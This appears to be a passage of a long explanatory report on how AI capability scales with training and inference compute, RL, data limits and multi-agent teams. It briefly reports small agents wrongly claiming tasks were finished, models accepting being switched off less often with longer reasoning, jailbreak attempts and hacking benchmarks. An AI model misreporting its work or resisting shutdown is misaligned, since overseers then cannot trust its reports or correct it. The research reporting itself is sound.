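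The rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not always apply. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays the same at every budget only if α and β are equal. The rule also minimises loss only for a given training budget, while most developers care about the cost of running the model too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models far beyond the ratio on purpose. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 20% more training compute than Chinchilla and end up with a slightly higher loss, 1.95, but it would cost about a ninth as much to run per token. Meta made roughly this choice for its smaller Llama 3 model in 2024.

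Scaling laws have to be fitted again for each new training method. For example, diffusion language models fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), they do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes, and correspondingly fewer parameters. As compute increases, model size and data still grow at about the same rate, as in Chinchilla's rule, but nobody could have known which part of the rule would still hold without running the experiment again.

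### From loss to ability

People use language models for particular skills, but a model's loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of these tokens have little to do with any one skill. If one token in 10,000 depends on long multiplication, a model could master that skill with hardly any change in its loss.

Task scores can also jump while loss falls smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that were generally true, a developer could not know from small experiments what a larger model would be able to do.

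Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes 0.1% of such tasks. At 80% per step it completes 11%, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like no progress followed by a sudden rise. The three found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth curve.

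Later work has found jumps that this explanation doesn't cover. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss and found that scores on several benchmarks stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, and then rose, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, the model in each run either learned the skill or didn't, and larger models were more likely to learn it. A chart with one run per size can show a sudden jump even though the odds of success change gradually.

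The scoring probably accounts for most of the published examples, but forecasters often still need to predict the all-or-nothing score, because a customer who needs a working program can't use one that is 90% right. To predict it, they have to find a smooth measure in advance and know how it translates into finished tasks. OpenAI's researchers managed this in one case, before GPT-4 was complete, when they predicted its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Their report also describes a task on which models had been getting worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

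Loss and ability are more closely linked when the training recipe is fixed and the test is narrow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them further to solve chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always solved more puzzles afterwards. The relation was curved, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of further training.

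### Reinforcement learning

The further training in the chess study was mainly reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems, a program grades the answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Developers now use RL heavily for mathematics, programming and tool use, but until 2025 they had no equivalent of the Chinchilla experiments to guide them.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on such a study. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its success on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

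R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, close to the value they measured for their best recipe, a run has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid. After that, more compute adds very little unless the developer changes something else.

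Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they had tested into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and performance over the next 50,000 followed it closely. Some other recipes looked better early on but levelled off sooner. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of ScaleRL differed by only about 0.02. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Each ceiling therefore applies to a particular combination of model and method, and a fairly small technical fix can raise it.

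The predictions covered only a doubling of compute, on problems of the same kind as those in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether they hold more widely. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. Over the first 200 training steps, an S-curve and a straight line (on a logarithmic compute axis) fitted almost equally well, so the results up to that point could not show whether a ceiling was near. The two forecasts separated only when they continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

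Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. After training on mathematics, the scores of the Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A curve for one ability is therefore a poor guide to unmeasured abilities, some of which may get worse. Even within a single task, the trained model often did better than the original on the first attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts, because training had narrowed its range of approaches. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, however, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

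How much RL is worthwhile depends on the pretraining. Shen and colleagues tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL in chess models and found that models with more pretraining data gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the total budget to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar link between pretraining and RL gains in mathematics, but no one has published such a test at the scale of leading commercial models.

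Outsiders have had only a few charts to work from for those models. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1, to estimate that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude. Results for o1 and its successor o3 together fitted this rate, rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord added that RL had seemed cheap only because it started at around 1% of the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

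Critics replied that companies had published too little to support firm conclusions (one xAI chart that Ord relied on had no numbers) and that a better method could change the rate. Khatri's results support the second point, since recipes differed in both efficiency and ceiling. The comparison also treats RL and inference as alternatives, but much of RL's benefit comes from teaching a model to use long reasoning. A model without that training would probably gain much less from 100 times the inference compute. Ord's arithmetic correctly describes OpenAI's early reasoning models on one competition, but it does not establish a general rule for RL.

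### When the data runs out

Under Chinchilla's rule, the supply of data limits how much compute is useful. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and some repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also projected in 2024 that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. By the same rule, a run of that size would need about 800 trillion tokens. A developer with less text can still use the compute to train a larger model, but the data term in the formula stops shrinking, so returns diminish faster.

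In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to four passes reduced loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

Models can also write new training text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of models on the output of the last and found that rare kinds of content disappeared first, then quality collapsed. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the collapse did not occur if developers kept the original human text and added the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what they do in practice. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to measure the benefit of synthetic text. Training on web text that a model had rephrased was no better than training on ordinary web text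 alone, but models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets.

Synthetic data helps most where a program can check it. A model can attempt a million programming exercises, and a developer can keep only the solutions that pass the tests, which add information the model did not have. RL works in much the same way, but the scarce resource is good problems rather than text. Khatri and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems and dropped each problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. No such program exists for essays, business plans or legal advice, so developers have to rely on human judgement or another model's evaluation.

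Generating synthetic text also takes compute, which C = 6ND leaves out. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training on it, so a model ten times as large as the one being trained uses more than three times as much compute to generate each token as the smaller model uses to train on it once.

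## Experiments that vary the budget for a task

Testers can leave a finished model unchanged and vary only the inference compute it may use on each task. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI did this with 12 models and seven benchmarks, using budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, though they didn't run every model on every benchmark.

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many fields), and HealthBench Hard (difficult medical conversations). They added results from two earlier AISI hacking tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must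 break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

In the main experiment, each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it was told after each answer whether the answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that the answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. A separate model ended the attempt if at least three answers in a row were essentially the same.

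### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table compares scores at the highest budget that testers usually allow with scores at the highest budget in the experiment. The last column shows the average gain in score for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
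| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Gains on TerminalBench were small because the budget did not grow much; scores were still climbing quickly as it increased. Gains on SWE-Bench Pro were also small, but because scores had nearly stopped rising. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference to scores.

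The two large gains are uncertain. Their spreads are almost as big as the averages, so some models gained far more than others. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. On HLE the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured whether each curve was still rising at the end. They counted a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points, a rate of 1 point per tenfold increase. By this standard, every model was still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens and on the capture-the-flag puzzles at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off before 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. In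 the network attack, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off, probably because the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got stuck at a low level and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

A curve can be flat because a model stopped before using its whole budget. In the runs without feedback, models used all their tokens in about a third of attempts on TerminalBench but in at most 8% on the other four benchmarks. The remaining attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens would probably have changed little in those attempts, but other tools or instructions might have helped the model find a new approach. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent design throughout and describe their results as a lower bound on what extra inference compute can achieve.

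### What newer models do with a large budget

A newer model could score higher because it solves tasks that older models never solved, needs fewer tokens, or succeeds more often on tasks that older models solved only occasionally. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects by counting a task as solvable by a model if at least two of the model's attempts succeeded.

Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in the study, and the tasks that only they could solve tended to be the harder ones. For a task of average difficulty, the chance that it was within reach, as estimated with a statistical model, was higher for the newest model than for the oldest by 49 percentage points on capture-the-flag puzzles, 63 on FrontierMath and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also succeeded more consistently on the tasks within their reach, except on HealthBench.

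Token savings were less regular. On capture-the-flag puzzles it could solve, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. On the puzzles that every model could solve, it needed about 40% as many. There was no clear saving on FrontierMath and HLE.

On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag puzzles, each tenfold increase in tokens also tended to raise newer models' scores more than older models' scores. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate how much better a new model is, and the error may grow from one generation to the next. This matters most for safety tests, because a well-funded attacker will not be limited to the tester's budget.

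### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to run the same model on the same problem again. If the attempts are independent, this works like blind search. With a chance p of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it repaired 56% at least once, while the best system of the time repaired 43% with a single attempt. With more attempts, a model with only 160 million parameters went from solving 0.27% of competition mathematics problems to solving 57%, perhaps partly through lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. But no model from the same family,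 including one with 12 billion parameters, solved any of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

In SWE-bench Lite, 250 attempts left 44% of the faults unrepaired, because the chance of repair differs greatly from one fault to another. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of repair per attempt, 27 attempts would have been enough to repair 99% of them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how such differences slow the average improvement. If the success chance p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems in a benchmark, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. For a single problem with p = 1/2, the chance of failure after 9 attempts is only 0.2%. Each problem follows the formula, but the hardest ones make up most of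 those still unsolved. Under mild conditions, the unsolved share shrinks as the power law k^(−b) exactly when the density of problems with a small success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1). Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this pattern in data on mathematics problems and on attempts to make models break their safety rules.

Across a whole benchmark, attempts are not independent, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. In the example with evenly spread chances, a new problem has a 1/2 chance of being solved on the first attempt. After nine failures, the chance that the tenth attempt succeeds is 1/11.

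Attempts on a single problem may also not be independent. A model that misreads a question in the same way every time will fail however often it tries. A model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them, as often happened in the AISI experiment. If several attempts use the same computer, one may damage files that the next needs.

Training can change how much repeated attempts help. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of a system that learns from examples and then gets k tries at each problem. In this model, the failure rate falls as a power of k, and the exponent grows with the number of training examples until it reaches a limit set by the problems. Levi concludes that a developer should first train until the exponent is near its limit, then increase the number of attempts. Simulations and two small experiments agreed with the theory.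 But language models don't always behave this way. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training often raised success on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts.

### Recognising a right answer

Making more attempts at a problem helps little if there is no way to tell which attempts succeeded. Brown and colleagues define coverage as the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On competition mathematics, the coverage of Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. To choose one answer per problem without knowing the solution, they tried a majority vote and a second model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the best improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

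Voting fails when the right answer is rare. If 5% of attempts give the right answer and 20% give the same wrong one, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

For some tasks, a program can check the answers. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and software often comes with tests. But tests can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected solutions that the benchmark listed as correct. Wrongly accepted answers do more harm as the number of attempts grows. If a test passes one wrong program in a thousand, 1,000 attempts at a problem the model cannot solve will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues looked for this error on HLE, which was graded by a language model, and found that the grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

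Their comparison of runs with and without feedback shows how much a reliable check helps. On HLE, submitting more answers raised scores by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no clear effect on whether a model eventually found a right answer. Feedback may have mattered less on software and command-line tasks than on HLE because models can run some checks of their own on those tasks.

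People who ask expert questions seldom have a grader who already knows the answer, so the runs without feedback are closer to ordinary use. Their main scores still overstate what a user would get, because they give credit for a right answer that the model later abandons. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

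### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester can use a budget of 10 million tokens for one long attempt or for ten separate attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at each benchmark's largest budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. Compared with one long attempt, ten short ones raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench (where they counted any answer above the median score as a success). The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

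Splitting the budget helps only once each part is big enough for a serious attempt. Ten attempts overtook one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE, but only at 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An expert question needs a few thousand tokens of thought, whereas an agent that repairs software must first read the code, and ten agents have to read it ten times. (A team of agents that divided the work between them might avoid this waste.)

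Newer models gained less from splitting a budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one. They had apparently become better at noticing a failed approach and trying another within the same attempt, which used to be the main advantage of starting again.

### When a larger budget does not help

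Giving some models more tokens for reasoning can make them less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, they told the model that someone has an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with written reasoning switched off. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with irrelevant code. In its written reasoning, the model considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material.

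In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which was the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. When the prompt included some students with their real grades, the problem mostly disappeared.

The drops were largest when the length of reasoning was left to the model. DeepSeek's R1 answered each counting question five times, and with five distractions its accuracy was about 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. This does not show that length caused the errors, because a model may also write more after its reasoning has gone wrong. The experiments in which Gema and colleagues set the budget are better evidence of cause, but their results were more mixed. R1's accuracy on the counting task did not show the same drop. On logic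 puzzles, Opus 4 first improved, then got worse, then recovered as the budget grew.

Accuracy didn't decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and it declined for only some models on the special tasks. The results show that more reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Longer reasoning also changed some answers on safety tests. When models were asked how they felt about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while the share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed little change.

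Small agents often waste extra steps. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own hardware, on 361 tasks that required clicking and typing on a computer desktop. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 used more compute per task but hardly increased success for most models. Fewer runs stopped at the step limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly reporting that it had finished. Letting the agents see earlier screenshots helped more than giving them extra steps. When they could see one earlier screenshot as well as the current one, average success rose from about 18% to over 25%. Four earlier screenshots raised it to 28.6%, while eight gave 27.2% and used more compute.

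Larger agents can have a similar weakness on long projects. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours and one powerful processor to improve a small language model by further training. The agents were good at fixing errors and adjusting settings, but they changed strategy from one training run to the next in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%), for instance by switching to another training method or source of data. The strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually began by adjusting all the model's parameters, and OpenAI's Codex usually adjusted only a small set.

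Lim and colleagues then ran their own experiments with Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the agent a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed its results. With these additions, the agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens and did much better, but most of its gains came early. On school mathematics, the last 11 million tokens or so raised the trained model's score by only 2.1 points. On a harder competition, about 14 million more tokens led to one more solved problem, which could easily have been chance. The agent followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for refining its current strategy and none of the 21 for changing it.

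To find out whether a different strategy would have helped, the researchers copied some runs partway through. One copy continued as before, and the other received a single human instruction to switch strategy, with the same budget remaining. The redirected copy did better on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points. The agent could therefore carry out a better plan with the resources it had, but extra tokens alone did not lead it to choose one.

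Lim and colleagues tracked token use but did not vary it separately from the other aids, so their figures don't isolate the effect of tokens. They also left out several newer models, including Claude Opus 5, because they gave erratic results or had been trained on the test questions. The newest agents may change course more readily than those tested.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

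If more training and more inference can each raise a score, a developer can reach the same score with less of one and more of the other. The exchange rate is the extra inference compute needed to make up for a given cut in training compute.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training compute and inference compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The size of the search, and therefore the inference compute, can be changed after training. On a 9 × 9 board, a version with ten times the training compute could play equally well with a search about 15 times smaller. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

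Jones had thought of inference compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he decided the key difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. He also found that a player with twice the training compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Blind search would give the same odds, because a player with twice the compute could draw twice as many random numbers and would have a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest.

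In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson repeated the Hex experiment and found that the rate depends on how well the program plays. According to Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, their account of the work, saving one order of magnitude in training cost weak players about 1.6 orders in inference. For strong players the rate nearly reversed, and 1.6 orders of training were worth only 1.1 of inference. At perfect play no trade was possible, because a larger network could not replace the search. They also studied other methods, including repeated attempts and the removal of unneeded parameters, and suggested these rough rates, in orders of magnitude:

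| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 | about 1 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 2–3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

They had seen the last rate only in programming and formal mathematics. All three rates predate models trained to reason at length, and each holds only over a limited range. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts that range at a few orders of magnitude in many cases, with diminishing returns after that. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by Toby Ord, gives a similar rate: ten times the inference compute is often equivalent to 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pretraining compute. Ord took this figure from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent support.

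Whether such a trade saves compute overall depends on how often people use the model. Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, and that one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 15 times as much per answer to match it. The smaller training run saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but each answer uses an extra 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the saving is gone after about 640 million answers. A company with many millions of users would soon exceed that number, but a group that needs only a few thousand very good answers would save compute with the smaller training run.

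Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the same total inference compute, the smaller model could make more attempts, and it had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always the better choice. Coverage assumes a perfect way to identify correct answers, so the smaller model's advantage would shrink or vanish for a user who had to choose one answer without it.

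*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups published test results by the models' training compute and averages the ten best results at each level of token use. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is an arithmetic error.

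The corrected figure is almost the same as Jones's 1.18, but the match is probably a coincidence. Jones counted compute, whereas Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, and a token from a smaller model takes less compute. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. The 14.4-fold increase in tokens would then be only a 4.6-fold increase in compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. The data are also observational, because the models came from different developers at different times. Those with more training compute may also have had better data and methods, and comparing the ten best in each group cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of compute.

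A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at three levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more per token.

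The amount of inference compute needed to make up for less training differs between the two tests. When the larger model gains more from each token, the gap between the models widens as both receive more tokens, so inference is a poor substitute for training. This tended to happen on the harder benchmarks, and it agrees with AISI's finding that newer models often gain more from a large budget. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two models with three settings each. If it holds, a law that limits training compute would restrict some abilities more than others.

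The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls rapidly, as Epoch AI's *How Persistent Is the Inference Cost Burden?* points out. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one broad set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Even at the lowest of these rates, an attempt that costs $1,000 today would cost about $37 in a year.

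## Many agents and large projects

A developer with a larger budget can run more agents instead of one agent for longer. The simplest way is to give several copies of a model the same task, as AISI did when it compared ten short attempts with one long one. Agents can also divide a job between them, check each other's work or vote on an answer, but coordination uses part of the budget.

### Limits on speed

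In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can do at the same time. If a share f of the work must happen in sequence, N workers finish the job

1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

times as fast as one. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours must happen in sequence. With 19 agents, the other 95 hours shrink to 5 and the job takes 10 hours. With 950 agents they shrink to 6 minutes, but the job still takes 5.1 hours. The 950 agents are therefore 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents could be more than 20 times as fast.

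Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs. If 950 agents search 950 times as much data and the sequential part still takes 5 hours, they spend most of their time on useful work.

The law also leaves out communication, which makes large teams slower. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Five people form 10 pairs and twenty form 190. Agents have similar trouble. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, described an early design in which agents locked a shared file while they claimed tasks through it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. By Amdahl's formula,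 the speedup would be equally small if 37% of the work had to be done in sequence. Cursor had more success when some agents planned the work and others carried it out.

Larger teams of agents can also use more tokens for the same job. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes application development tasks in which tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as teams grew. Token use does not measure how good the applications were, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

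### When voting beats one stronger agent

A team that votes can easily do better than any of its members, but it is harder to beat a single agent that gets the whole team's budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when a team can do so. In the paper's main model, agents answer a yes-or-no question. An agent's edge over guessing is 2p − 1, where p is its chance of being right, so an agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.1. While the edge is small, it grows in proportion to x^β, where x is the agent's compute.

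The team forms a tree. Agents vote in groups of b, and each group passes its majority verdict up to the next level, where the verdicts form new groups. A tree is useful because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A combiner that can read 200,000 tokens has room for 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each. Without that limit, sending every report to one combiner would always be at least as good, because summaries made along the way can only lose information.

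Each level of the tree multiplies a small edge by about

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g).

Here g is the gain from a majority vote among b independent agents, which is 1.875 for groups of five. The correlation ρ measures how often the agents make the same mistakes, and γ is 1 minus twice the chance that a message reverses a vote. If the agents err independently and no message reverses a vote, five agents with an edge of 0.1 have a joint edge of about 0.19. If ρ is 0.3 and one message in ten reverses a vote, α falls to 1.29. If ρ stays at 0.3 but one message in five reverses a vote, α is 0.97, so each further level brings the answer closer to a coin toss.

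These losses greatly increase the number of agents needed to double a team's edge, from about six times as many in the ideal case to 80 times as many at α = 1.29. At that α, the team can outperform a single agent only if the single agent would need more than 80 times the compute to double its own edge. In general, the team's edge grows as N^s, where N is the number of agents and s = log α / log b, and the team can outperform a single agent only if s is greater than β. Liu and colleagues prove that s never exceeds 1/2, so doubling the edge takes at least four times as many agents, however well they communicate. Even a team with a high enough s needs a budget that covers its messages, and its edge eventually stops growing if those messages are unreliable.

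Shared errors also limit teams that average numerical estimates. If the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, is 0.3 and messages are perfect, ten agents reduce the average squared error to 37% of one agent's, and adding more agents can't reduce it below 30%. This is a problem for teams made of copies of one model, which tend to make the same errors.

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only on simulated agents that behave as the model assumes, so the close match confirms the mathematics but doesn't test the assumptions. Their voting model also leaves out two of the best reasons to use many agents. One is dividing up the work, since the agents in the model all answer the same question. The other is that when a program can check answers, as it can for many proofs, the team needs only one right answer instead of a majority.

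### Trials with equal budgets

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of several Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90% on an internal test of research questions. Its teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times as many for its single agents, so the larger budget may account for much of the gain.

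To separate the two effects, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents that had the same tools, prompts and total compute. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, mostly in teams of three or four. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a combiner joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated each other. Hybrid teams had both a lead agent and some direct discussion. The table gives average scores across models.

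| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
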